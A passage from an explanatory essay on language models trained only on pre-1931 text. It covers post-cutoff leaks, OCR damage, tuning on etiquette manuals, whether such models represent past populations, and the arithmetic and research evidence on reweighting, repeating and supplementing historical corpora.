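| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The best modern models are much better than talkie, even at writing in a voice from the past, but they overdo it. Underwood and colleagues found that they put "thee" and "thou" where no one would have used them and made female characters exaggeratedly pious. A student who asked a modern model about Victorian women could get a more conservative picture than the sources support.

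Underwood and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with the descriptions of the writers shuffled, so that a question about India might come with a description of an American fashion writer. Its score for writing in a given voice fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the description clearly matters. But the model kept most of its score without the right description, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can tell a nationalist's view from an official's. Underwood and colleagues did not report the same check for talkie.

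The benchmark and the models it tests both rely on published writing. The benchmark's makers acknowledge that such writing mostly records elite experience, and that it would be very hard to build a test of whether a model represents people drawn at random from the streets of 1850. Basu is a useful corrective to Macaulay, but as a physician who wrote books in English, he was also part of an elite.

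### Leaks from after the cutoff

The historical model talkie contains some information from after its cutoff, which such models are supposed to exclude. It can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text gets into the training data through wrongly dated documents and the introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books.

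The leaks seem to be small. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and a correct account for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. Accepting answers without the right year raised the figure for later events to 0.9%. TypewriterLM's figures for later events were no higher than 0.6%. Luo and colleagues traced one of its leaks, about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, to a catalogue entry that dated a whole series by its first year, so later volumes got past the filter.

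Kocur's largest model gave wrong answers about modern events, which suggests that its training corpus contained little modern text. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described it as an accident that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669.

These checks cover facts, but Luo and colleagues warn that modern social values could leak in unnoticed. Such a leak would probably make a model's moral answers more modern, so it could explain why talkie sometimes disagreed with the old polls, if the polls were more conservative. It can't explain why talkie's answers differ so much from GPT-5.5's.

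### What bad scans do to a model

In controlled tests, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For a given amount of computing, models learned 30% as efficiently from conventional OCR text as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. OCR software built on modern language models is more accurate but sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text, so the researchers are developing their own.

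The loss probably affects some writers more than others. The study of British newspapers found misread words concentrated in cheap papers and Liberal ones. If a model learns less from a garbled page than from a clean one, it will learn less per page from a penny paper than from a well-printed book. That would add to the selection effect and wouldn't show up in counts of documents or tokens, but nobody has measured it.

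Newspaper columns cause a further problem. In the Polish corpus, Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand and gave up on nine, mostly because the software had run neighbouring columns or articles together. In the other eleven, fewer than 1% of the characters were wrong. A model can probably still learn from text with errors like "yeeterday", but it can't recover an argument whose lines alternate with those of a shipping notice.

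### Etiquette manuals and a modern judge

Talkie's makers also had to teach it to hold a conversation. Ordinary post-training examples would have brought in modern knowledge and manners, so they made their own from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. One of these books was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859.

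The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, thinks this choice had a large effect. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Breen, 2026), he argues that the base model can give detailed information about the 1920s, while the conversational version sounds closer to the late Victorian period. When he asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. One reply named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as president. Etiquette books also prescribe behaviour, so the answers of a model tuned on them may sound more certain about the duties of wives and children than they would from pretraining alone.

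One of Anthropic's Claude models then scored talkie's answers for how well they followed instructions. Talkie's makers trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answers, which raised its average score from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, and then tuned it again on conversations with another Claude model. They concede that such training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and a smaller version answered in the numbered lists typical of modern chatbots afterwards. Although Claude did not grade moral views, it could have favoured careful, modern-sounding answers over blunt ones.

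Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Every answer in its tuning examples uses only words from a single passage published before 1914 and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A Claude model wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and a tuned copy of TypewriterLM wrote them for a larger set of 287,860. TypewriterLM is probably less modern than talkie, but it is less capable. It gave a full account of only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff.

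It is unclear how much of this affects the twelve moral items. Yakura and colleagues say the model that completed the stems had no instruction tuning, but elsewhere they call the talkie system in their experiment instruction-tuned. If the base model supplied the answers, the etiquette manuals and Claude did not influence them. If the conversational version did, the manuals may have shifted its answers towards 1859 and Claude may have shifted them towards 2026, but the size of either effect is unknown. Running the same stems on both versions would show how much the tuning changes the answers.

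### Can a model stand in for people who are dead?

In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the psychologist Michael Varnum and three colleagues proposed that historical models could let psychologists study people they can no longer survey. They hoped such models would reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people whose writings went into them. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* describes the idea as a way of doing psychology outside a modern context. For example, a researcher might give a model a standard questionnaire on trust or obedience and treat its answers as a participant's.

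The makers of Ranke-4B have similar hopes. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth (2025), in *History LLMs*, write that models with a fixed cutoff reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgements more reliably than modern models do, and could be used to measure attitudes from before surveys existed. Their article gives no figures for this. It also reports a warning from another researcher, Ahmad, that such models condense archives shaped by colonial power and by which documents happened to survive, and may reproduce the hierarchies in those archives.

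In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026), Thierry Poibeau argues that models trained only on old text model the surviving archive rather than simulate past minds or populations. Literacy, genre and preservation have all shaped that archive. He proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, claims about discourse (how people wrote and argued about a subject) and claims about populations.

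Talkie's sentence about interracial marriage can be read as a claim about texts, discourse or the population. The first claim is that more of the writing on the subject in talkie's corpus is disapproving than approving. The model's samples are fair evidence for this, apart from the effects of OCR and tuning. The second is that writers of the time commonly gave domestic harmony as a reason against such marriages, which a historian could check by finding the passages. The third is that most people in 1930 agreed. More samples from talkie would not support this, however many were drawn.

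Varnum has acknowledged the problem of who wrote the texts. In an interview with Scientific American, he suggested weighting a model's responses to correct for it, and checking them against other historical records where these exist. The weighting would use the same arithmetic as giving two groups of writers equal shares of a corpus, but would apply it to the model's answers. Weighting the answers a model gives as a woman, for example, is sound only if they resemble those of real women, and male novelists wrote many of the women's voices in old print. Weighting also can't supply the views of people who left no text.

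Several people who build or use these models agree with Poibeau. Yakura and colleagues call talkie a "generative extension of what was written and preserved" and say it should not be treated as a person sampled from a historical population. Breen thinks chatting with a simulated Abraham Lincoln is a dead end, because a model has no access to the inner lives of the people whose published words it learned from. He thinks such a model could still help historians explore the assumptions and authorities that writers of a period took for granted.

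Their position is stronger on present evidence. Varnum's proposal needs a case where a historical model's answers match an independent record of what ordinary people thought, and the only published comparison uses eight late polls. The weaker claim, that a historical model can reveal patterns in old print, has some support because talkie did better than its modern twin on Chronologic.

### Telling the two causes apart

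The clearest sign of a selection effect in any of these models is who they write as. Breen asked 70 copies of talkie for their profession, age and home. The personas were overwhelmingly male, and a surprising number lived in London. Typical professions included physician, journalist and gentleman. About half of the population was female, whatever people believed at the time, so the period can't explain the imbalance. The etiquette manuals may have contributed, but the counts of authors would predict a skew in the same direction.

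This does not show how much writing by the missing women and labourers would have changed talkie's moral answers. On some subjects, outside evidence suggests that the answers partly reflect the period. In 1930 about 30 of the 48 American states banned interracial marriage, so hostility to it was not limited to people who wrote books. The laws are also imperfect evidence, since most Black people in the South could not vote for the legislators who kept these laws. The tests provide no comparable evidence on married women's paid work or spanking children.

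A simple experiment would be to give talkie's base model the twelve stems, each preceded by a short description of the writer, as Chronologic does, and compare its answers for a clergyman with those for a woman novelist or a trade unionist. If the answers hardly differed, and an earlier test had shown that the model could distinguish those writers, a period effect among people who got into print would be the likelier explanation. If they differed widely, the overall answer would depend heavily on who had written most of the corpus.

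Running the same stems on TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B would add a second check. The three models were trained on different corpora, so a view that appeared in only one might come from a particular library or type of publication. A view common to all three could still reflect the barriers every author had to pass. Differences in cutoff and tuning would also complicate the comparison.

The training text of the Ranke-4B version that stops in 1946 overlaps with more than a decade of Gallup polls, including the 1936 question about married women who worked although their husbands could support them. Researchers could compare this version's answers with polls from the same years, which they can't do with talkie. They could then compare its answers with those of earlier versions to see whether the views had shifted. They would first have to remove Gallup's newspaper columns from the training text,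 or the model might repeat the published results.

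## Evidence on reweighting the corpus

Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, and polling companies correct for this by counting some answers more heavily. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If 80 of 100 respondents are men but men are half of the population, each man gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each woman gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted sample is then equivalent to one with 50 men and 50 women.

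The reweighted result is noisier because 20 women now supply half of it. A standard formula from the statistician Leslie Kish divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 100²/156.25 = 64, so the poll is about as precise as an unweighted one with 64 respondents.

Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample, because the formula divides by the group's sample share, which is zero. A pollster can interview the people a sample missed, but a developer can't interview Victorian housemaids. Beelen and colleagues point out that some perspectives are absent from the archive, so even further scanning would not recover them.

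### A budget for 260 billion tokens

A developer can reweight a corpus by multiplying the training penalty for each document by its weight. The other way is to repeat documents that deserve more weight and drop some of the rest. In either case, the developer has to know how often the model will go over the neglected text:

passes = target share × tokens in the training run ÷ tokens the group wrote

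Suppose that a corpus has 260 billion tokens, like talkie's, and that the training run is the same length. A neglected group wrote 1% of the corpus, or 2.6 billion tokens. (The 1% is an illustrative figure.)

| Group's target share | Tokens read from the group | Passes over its text | Other text used |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (no change) | 2.6 billion | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 26 billion | 10 | 91% |
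| 25% | 65 billion | 25 | 76% |

Smaller corpora leave less room to give a source more weight by repeating it, because developers often already train on them more than once. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on about 140 billion tokens from a corpus of 54 billion, or 2.59 passes. The corpus includes 39 million tokens of Old Bailey trial reports, which contain testimony from servants and labourers. Raising these reports to 1% of the training run would take about 36 passes over them.

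### What a repeated page is worth

The usual rule of thumb is that training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. One large model, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a held-out loss (average prediction error on text kept out of training) 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion. Further passes brought worthwhile gains up to about 16, after which the gains shrank very quickly.

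They summarised the decline in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective data is U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15)). For the group in the budget example, 10 passes would be equivalent to about 20 billion fresh tokens, and 25 passes to about 34 billion. Those 25 passes add up to 65 billion tokens of training, so they would be about half as useful as 65 billion tokens of new writing by the same group. The effective data can never exceed 16 times the original text, which for this group is about 42 billion tokens.

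Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated the whole corpus, whereas reweighting repeats only part of it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied partial repetition in more than 2,000 training runs. In their main experiments, they mixed a small amount of German text with a practically unlimited supply of English and measured the loss on German. The best number of passes over the German text rose to 15 or 20, apparently because the fresh English kept the model from overfitting, or learning the quirks of particular documents at the expense of the language in general.

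On this evidence, 10 passes look reasonable and 25 look excessive. But the best number of passes fell as models grew, and the largest model tested had 805 million parameters, a sixteenth of talkie's 13 billion. The best number also fell as the amount of scarce text grew. In a test with two scarce sources, it was about 30 for the smallest sets and under 7 for the largest. The group in the example has a lot of text by that standard, which suggests fewer passes. However, the best number rose with the length of training, and the run in the example is longer than the runs tested.

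Trials on a small model can mislead a developer about how many times to repeat text when training a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, repeated sets of 100 million tokens that made up 80% of the training text. For a model with 520 million parameters, the best count they tested was 8 passes for medical abstracts and 12 for court opinions. The counts that had suited a model with 80 million parameters gave much worse results on the larger model.

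Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They devoted 10% of the training run to repeated documents, as in the middle case of the budget example, and varied how many documents shared that 10%, and so how often each was repeated. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst at around 155 repeats, where it performed no better than a model trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computation.

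The worst point came at fewer repeats in larger models. Extending the researchers' fitted trend to 13 billion parameters would put the worst point at about 5 repeats, but that is far beyond the range of their data. They warn against treating the formula as exact for very large models.

The two sets of results differ partly because Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated a random selection of the same educational web pages that filled the rest of the corpus. Fresh pages would have taught the model the same things and more. Sedova and colleagues repeated text that the model couldn't learn from elsewhere, and tested the model on that kind of text. Writing by a neglected group of authors falls somewhere between these two cases. Novels by middle-class women have much in common with novels by middle-class men, but fewer other texts could substitute for a weaver's memoir.

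The newest of these studies also gives some reason to think old books can be repeated with less harm than most text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) estimate that when a whole corpus is repeated, repeats fall to half the value of fresh text after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D is the number of tokens in the run and N is the number of parameters. At talkie's 20 tokens per parameter, that is between 5 and 6 passes, but they fitted the formula to models of at most 361 million parameters. Repeating only part of the corpus did less harm than the formula implied. In a separate test of seven kinds of text, 16 passes did the most harm on code, while the loss on books had not begun to rise.

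The spacing of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong trained a model on the same batch of text several times in a row, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the repeats over the whole run. Shuffling the batches within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01. A developer who repeats a set of memoirs should therefore spread out the copies.

Sedova and colleagues suggest defining scarce text more broadly as an alternative to heavy repetition. They compared repeating the top 1% of web pages, ranked by a quality filter, with using a wider band of good pages fewer times. After 30 billion tokens of training, the wider band gave a lower loss than the narrow one (2.33 versus 2.80). For working-class writing, a developer might supplement the memoirs with letters to radical newspapers and court testimony. Each addition would make the working-class label less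 exact, because editors and court reporters also shaped those texts.

### Where memorisation sets in

A model can reproduce a text word for word if the text appears often enough in its training data. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested this with public domain books in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They trained models on 83 billion tokens, 2% of which came from Project Gutenberg, and repeated excerpts between 1 and 128 times, with 500 excerpts at each level of repetition. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and checked how much of the rest it reproduced exactly.

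| Times repeated | Longest exact continuation, 8-billion-parameter model | Excerpts reproduced at that length |
|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewer than 8 | none over 50 tokens | 0 |
| 8 | 50 tokens | 2 |
| 16 | 5,000 tokens | 2 |
| 32 | 8,000 tokens | 46 |
| 128 | 8,000 tokens | 248 |

Ten passes would be near the start of this range, and 25 would approach the level at which the model could recite nearly a tenth of the excerpts at great length. A model with 1 billion parameters recited far less. Memorisation also depends on the size of the corpus. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that models memorised a passage less well when the same number of copies was spread through a larger corpus. Talkie's corpus is about three times the size of the one Xu and colleagues used, which should reduce memorisation, but talkie is also a larger model, which should increase it.

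Reciting a weaver's memoir does not infringe copyright where the book is in the public domain. But a model can memorize the memoir without learning how another weaver might have answered a different question, which is a problem for shaping the model's values.

Wei and colleagues also found that a model no longer retained the inserted passages if they appeared only in the first quarter of training. Putting the repeated text early would therefore reduce recitation. It might also reduce that text's influence on the model's views, since the experiment with stories about AI behaviour suggested that text has more effect per page late in training.

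### When weights lose their effect

An older study gives reason to doubt that weighting works in large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and made mistakes on one animal count up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early in training, but the effect largely disappeared after enough passes through the training data. A language model tuned to recognise paraphrases showed the same pattern.

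Weights matter when a model has to make some mistakes, because they determine how much each mistake counts. A large network can eventually classify every training photograph correctly, which leaves no mistakes for the weights to affect. Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect with L2 regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, but the result depended on the penalty's strength as well as on the weights. Dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training, did not restore it.

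Later work did more to explain the finding than to overturn it. Xu, Ye and Ruan's *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) gave a mathematical account of how weights interact with the way networks learn. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their findings suggest that weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps, as it always does in practice.

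Pretraining differs from sorting photographs because a model cannot predict every next word correctly. It has to divide its probability between the different endings its corpus gives a sentence, so repeating one kind of document should change the division. Heavy repetition could weaken this effect, because once a model can recite a memoir's next sentence from the previous page, further copies would do little to change its predictions on unfamiliar text. This is an inference from the two lines of research, and none of these papers tested it on opinions.

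### Methods that choose the weights

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) sets the weights automatically. It uses group-robust training, which tries to improve a model's worst results across groups of text instead of its average result. The method first trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model while repeatedly giving more weight to the sources where that model's loss is furthest above the reference model's. The average weights from this second run become the mixture for the large model.

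In simplified form, the method multiplies each source's weight by e raised to the power of its gap and rescales the weights to total 100%. Two sources with gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 that start at 50% each would move to 45% and 55%. Xie and colleagues used a model with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for one with 8 billion. Compared with the same large model trained on the standard mixture, its average accuracy on a set of tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it reached the standard model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

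The sources in the experiment were categories such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. If a developer used groups of authors instead, the method would favour the groups whose writing the small model still had most to learn from, which would not necessarily be those that had trouble getting into print.

More recent methods train small models on many mixtures and predict the best mixture for a large model, either by regression, as in RegMix (2025), or with formulas for how loss falls as training grows. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) identified a common flaw in such trials. A short trial repeats scarce text fewer times than the full run will, so a large share of scarce text looks better in the trial than it would be in the full run. In the budget example, a trial one-sixteenth as long with 25% of its text from the neglected group would make only 1.6 passes over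 the group's writing, compared with 25 in the full run.

Their solution is to shrink the scarce text by the same factor as the trial, which here would mean using only about 160 million of the group's 2.6 billion tokens. In a test with Wikipedia articles and web pages, a single short trial missed the best share of web pages by 85 percentage points without this correction and by 10 with it. Sedova and colleagues instead accounted for repetition in their formula. Compared with the best mixture, mixtures chosen with their formula wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens, while a formula that counted repeated text as new wasted 88%.

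All of these methods are designed to lower loss, and Xie and colleagues also checked accuracy on tasks. None of the results described here includes a test of model values. A model with lower loss on labourers' writing is better at continuing a labourer's text, but a developer cannot infer from this how it will answer a moral question when nothing in the prompt suggests a labourer.

Liu and colleagues found that models tuned on survey answers exaggerated whichever side had the larger share. This is the closest evidence on values, but it is uncertain whether reweighting a pretraining corpus would have the same effect.

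### The missing experiment

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the mix of sources affected TypewriterLM, although Harvard's books supplied nearly all of its text. Among other historical models, the versions of Ranke-4B differ in their cutoff dates and Kocur's three Polish models differ mainly in size, so comparing them can't show how a different mix of authors would affect a model.

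The mixture arithmetic gives a rough prediction. Suppose, as before, that the dominant group backs a view 70% of the time and the neglected group backs it 20% of the time. If the neglected group wrote 1% of the text on the subject, a model given no clue about the writer would back the view 69.5% of the time. Raising the group's share to 10% would lower this to 65%, and raising it to 25% would lower it to 57.5%. So 25 passes over the group's text would lower the rate by 12 percentage points, and a program that always chose the most likely answer would still back the view.

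A researcher could check this by training three small historical models, which take little compute to train. The first would use the corpus as it stands, the second would repeat a neglected group's text, and the third would repeat an equal amount of text by randomly chosen authors. The third model is needed because heavy repetition can change a model whoever wrote the text. If only the second model's moral answers shifted towards the group's views, the likely cause would be who wrote the repeated text.

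### Unsigned pages and wrong labels

Reweighting by author requires knowing who the authors were, and most British newspaper articles of the period were unsigned. Even for books, the author's gender could be identified in little more than half of the Library of Congress records that Waldfogel examined. When labels are missing, a developer has to repeat the identified text more often. If only half of the neglected group's 2.6 billion tokens could be identified, filling 10% of the training run with them would take 20 passes instead of 10.

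Wrong labels can do more harm. Suppose a program finds all of the group's writing but also attributes 2% of everyone else's to it. Everyone else wrote 99% of the corpus, so the program would mislabel 5.1 billion tokens, twice as many as the group wrote. Two-thirds of the text the developer repeats would then be by people outside the group.

A developer could weight publications instead of authors. The Victorian press directories list each newspaper's price and declared politics, so a developer could give more weight to penny papers or radical ones without knowing who wrote the articles. These labels are crude, since someone of any class could have written for a penny paper, but they are available for far more of the text than author information is. For books, a developer could repeat only works by authors whom a person has checked, though this set will be small.

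### The few who were published

Survey weighting assumes that the people in a group who answered resemble those who did not, which is doubtful for old print. A labourer who published a book had unusual schooling, leisure or help, and often needed the approval of an editor or patron from another class. Repeating the book 25 times in the corpus gives more weight to that one labourer's opinions and to the editor's or patron's taste.

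The effect on the result depends on how the neglected group's published members differed from its other members. In the earlier example, the two groups are equally large, the neglected one wrote 15% of the text, and true support for the view is 45%. Only the opinions of the neglected group's published writers vary in the table.

| Support among the neglected group's published writers | Corpus as it stands | After equal weighting | True support |
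|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% (typical of their group) | 62.5% | 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| 80% | 71.5% | 75% | 45% |

In the middle row, weighting removes about a third of the error. In the last row it increases the error, which could happen if most of the labourers who got into print did so by writing pious tracts for a middle-class society. Pollsters have the same difficulty and weight their samples anyway, since a partial correction is often better than none, but they can compare their estimates with election results. A developer would need some independent record, such as petitions or the minutes of workers' meetings, to know which row applied.

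### Who chooses the target

A developer also has to decide what the corpus should represent, and no measurement can settle that choice. In the study of British newspapers, the assessment of the same collection changed with which of three targets it was compared to, and a whole corpus has even more possible targets. Matching the adult population of Britain would give women about half of the text. Matching the population of the Empire would give Indians most of it, but not enough English-language writing by Indians exists to do that.

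Critics can fairly object that reweighting replaces the biases of Victorian publishers with the preferences of a modern developer. But leaving the corpus alone is also a choice, because it keeps each group at whatever share publishers, librarians and scanning projects happened to give it. Weighting the corpus to raise test scores, as the Common Pile partly did, is a choice too. A developer can at least publish the weights and release the unweighted corpus, so that others can choose differently.

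Some targets also hurt a model's performance more than others. Sedova and colleagues mixed two scarce sources of different sizes into a larger corpus. Equal shares worked better when both sources had plenty of text. If both were very small, shares in proportion to their size gave a lower average loss, because equal shares meant repeating the smaller source too often. A developer who wants equal shares for several small groups of authors may therefore get a worse model of how they wrote.

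## Evidence on adding other sources and on later tuning

Reweighting works only on text already in the corpus. A developer who wants more writing by a neglected group can look for it in other collections. Another option is to keep the corpus as it is and change the model's answers with later training.

### How much period text is available

The table gives estimated sizes for six English-language collections of writing or testimony by people whose words are scarce in ordinary library scans, and compares each with talkie's corpus of 260 billion tokens. The estimates use a ratio of four tokens to three words. Any average length in the table is an assumption.

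| Collection | Basis of the estimate | Tokens | Share of 260 billion |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Black newspapers in Chronicling America | 332,551 pages at about 11,100 tokens | 3.7 billion | 1.4% |
| Old Bailey trial reports, 1674–1913 | 127 million words | 170 million | 0.07% |
| British working-class autobiographies | 700 at 60,000 words | 56 million | 0.02% |
| Women Writers Project | 400 texts at 50,000 words | 27 million | 0.01% |
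| 1930s interviews with formerly enslaved people | 2,300 at 1,500 words | 5 million | 0.002% |
| Schomburg collection of Black women writers | 50 works at 40,000 words | 3 million | 0.001% |

Together the six sources come to just under 4 billion tokens, or 1.5% of talkie's corpus, and more than nine-tenths of those tokens are from newspapers. Filling a tenth of a 260-billion-token training run would take six or seven passes through all six sources, which is within the range that looked reasonable for repeated text.

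The figure for tokens per page comes from *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, in which Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) extracted 16.3 billion tokens from 1,473,635 scans of newspapers at Boston Public Library. The estimate is rough because Black newspapers may have had less text on a page.

### Black newspapers

Chronicling America is a free newspaper database run by the Library of Congress and the National Endowment for the Humanities. Henry (2024), in *The Representational Database*, found 317 African American newspapers among its more than 4,000 titles. They make up nearly 8% of the titles but only 1.5% of the 22 million pages, while Black Americans were about 10% of the US population in 1930. One batch from 2022 contained 1,224 pages from 103 newspapers, or about 12 pages each. Counting titles therefore greatly overstates the coverage. The database also includes some newspapers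 published after 1930, which a model with talkie's cutoff could not use.

The free database Chronicling America lacks two of the most influential Black newspapers, the *Chicago Defender* and the *Pittsburgh Courier*. ProQuest sells access to complete scans of both. In 2007 the programme that funds Chronicling America excluded newspapers that someone had already digitised, so a commercial scan could keep a newspaper out. The rules are looser now, but Henry notes that contracts between libraries and subscription companies still block some titles. Issues from before 1931 are in the public domain, so the obstacle for a developer is getting the scans.

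A source that adds little to the whole corpus can supply much of its text on one subject. Suppose that 0.1% of talkie's corpus deals with lynching, none of it by Black journalists, and that 5% of the text in the Black newspapers does (both percentages are invented). The corpus would have 260 million tokens on the subject and the newspapers about 184 million. If the newspapers were added, Black journalists would have written about 41% of the text on lynching but only 1.4% of the whole corpus. A developer who already uses Chronicling America has these pages and would need to identify them and repeat them in training.

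Adding these Black newspapers reduces a selection effect without bringing in modern opinion. It also introduces a smaller one, because editors, ministers and teachers wrote more of the Black press than sharecroppers did.

### Books, trials and interviews

The Schomburg Center, a research library in New York, has put about 50 works by nineteenth-century Black women online. The Women Writers Project at Northeastern University has transcribed more than 400 texts that women published between 1526 and 1850. Its transcriptions are much cleaner than OCR, but readers generally need a subscription. Digital libraries already hold thousands of novels by white middle-class women, so the project would mainly add political and religious writing, genres with fewer women authors.

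Copyright is an extra obstacle to using working-class memoirs that stayed in manuscript. In Britain, old manuscripts that were still unpublished in August 1989 generally stay in copyright until the end of 2039. A weaver's unpublished memoir from 1850 can therefore still be under copyright, even though a sermon printed that year is free to use. People who had risen in life, joined a union or found religion were also more likely to write memoirs, because they had a story they thought worth telling.

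Shorthand writers took down the Old Bailey testimony, and publishers shortened it, often cutting the defence. Testimony about a stolen watch may help a model imitate a servant, but it reveals little about the servant's views on women's suffrage. The Old Bailey website's transcriptions are free only for non-commercial use. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues used a smaller selection of the testimony and added 193 million tokens of parliamentary debates, about five times as much text as they took from the court.

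The interviewer's race could change what formerly enslaved people said in the 1930s interviews. In *After the Fact*, the historians James Davidson and Mark Lytle compare two interviews with Susan Hamlin, a woman of about 100 in Charleston. She told a white interviewer that her former owner had been a good man, but she told a Black interviewer about whippings and the screams of people whose relatives had been sold. The historian Paul Escott compared the interviews as a group and found that people spoke more favourably of their former owners to white interviewers. White interviewers conducted most of the interviews, so a model trained on the whole collection would learn a milder account of slavery than many of these people gave in private. A developer could give more weight to the interviews conducted by Black staff, but there are few of those interviews.

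### Print in other languages

The official catalogues of British India list roughly 200,000 titles. If all of them survived and averaged 20,000 words, they would contain 4 billion words, which is about the number of tokens in all six English-language collections combined. Libraries have scanned only some of these books, and OCR software handles many Indian scripts poorly. There is no comparable estimate for African languages.

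Kocur's Polish corpus shows how much one person can collect when libraries have already scanned the texts. It has 3.1 billion words, compared with about a million in the annotated corpus that scholars had built earlier for 1830 to 1918. The holding libraries had stated that 93% of the documents from the Internet Archive were in the public domain. A slightly stricter language filter would have removed 373 files, including a large nineteenth-century encyclopedia that is one of the best sources in the corpus.

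It is uncertain how much Bengali text would change a model's English answers, since the effect of Chinese state news was strongest in languages with writing systems similar to Chinese. Translating the Bengali books into English first would avoid that problem, but a modern translation program could introduce modern vocabulary and attitudes.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford say adding other languages to talkie's corpus is a high priority, partly because it would bring in more diverse perspectives. They began with English because checking the data requires close familiarity with the sources, and they are native English speakers. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text.

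### Consent and community control

A text can be free of copyright even if the community it came from hasn't agreed to its use. In 1891 the US government published *The Sacred Formulas of the Cherokees*, in which the ethnographer James Mooney printed texts that Cherokee healers had written down for their own use. The book is in the public domain, so a developer can train on it without asking any Cherokee person. In 2019 an international network of Indigenous researchers published the CARE principles, under which Indigenous peoples should have authority over data about them and share in its benefits.

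Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, applies this idea. In 2018 volunteers recorded about 300 hours of Māori speech for the broadcaster in ten days. Te Hiku has kept control of the recordings and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori people. Such a condition is hard to enforce on a public corpus, because anyone can copy it.

Oral history raises a similar problem. In the early 1970s the historian Paul Thompson and his colleagues interviewed about 450 people who had grown up in Britain before the First World War. They chose people to match the occupations in the 1911 census, so the group includes servants and labourers, who rarely published anything. These interviews come closer than any collection in the table to a representative sample of the period. But the participants were recalling events from sixty years earlier, the recordings are still in copyright, and no one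 interviewed in 1971 could have agreed to have their words used to train a chatbot.

### What modern text changes

Modern openly licensed text is plentiful. Even without its old books and newspapers, Common Corpus is over four times the size of talkie's whole corpus. The rest includes writing from societies where women vote and slavery is illegal, so it can reduce a period effect.

Suppose that 62.5% of the old text on a subject backs a view, as in the earlier example, and only 5% of the modern text does. If the developer trains on equal amounts of each, a model with no clue about the writer should back the view about 34% of the time. But a prompt in Victorian prose gives a clue, and the model may then answer much as it did before the modern text was added, so modern text would help most with questions that sound modern.

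The resulting model would no longer be historical. Telling it to answer as if the year were 1900 would not undo the change because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. This is not a problem for a developer who wants a modern assistant, but historians would need a separate model.

### Warnings and rewriting

Arnett and colleagues use the total of Celadon's five scores to decide which passages of old print get a content warning and which get rewritten. If the total is between 4 and 6, or if a single category scores 3 and the rest score 0, Llama 3.1 writes a warning explaining why the passage might be harmful. If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage, keeping as much of its style and context as possible.

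Two categories can contribute at most 6 points, so a passage must score in at least three to be rewritten. A chapter that argues for white supremacy and scores 3 for race and 0 for everything else would get a warning. That is defensible if the aim is to preserve evidence, but the passages with the most categories of harm get the strongest treatment, and they aren't necessarily the most persuasive.

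When a passage contained only hatred, Llama sometimes replaced the passage with an argument against it. The corpus would then contain a document that looks Victorian but was written by Llama. Arnett and colleagues did not train a language model on the altered text, so its effect on model values is unknown.

Libraries face a similar choice with offensive terms in their catalogues. *Don’t Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2025) argues for explaining these terms, since removing them risks erasing part of history. The project also asks affected communities to help collect the terms and define their context. A training corpus has millions of passages, so its developers would probably need software to write most of the explanations.

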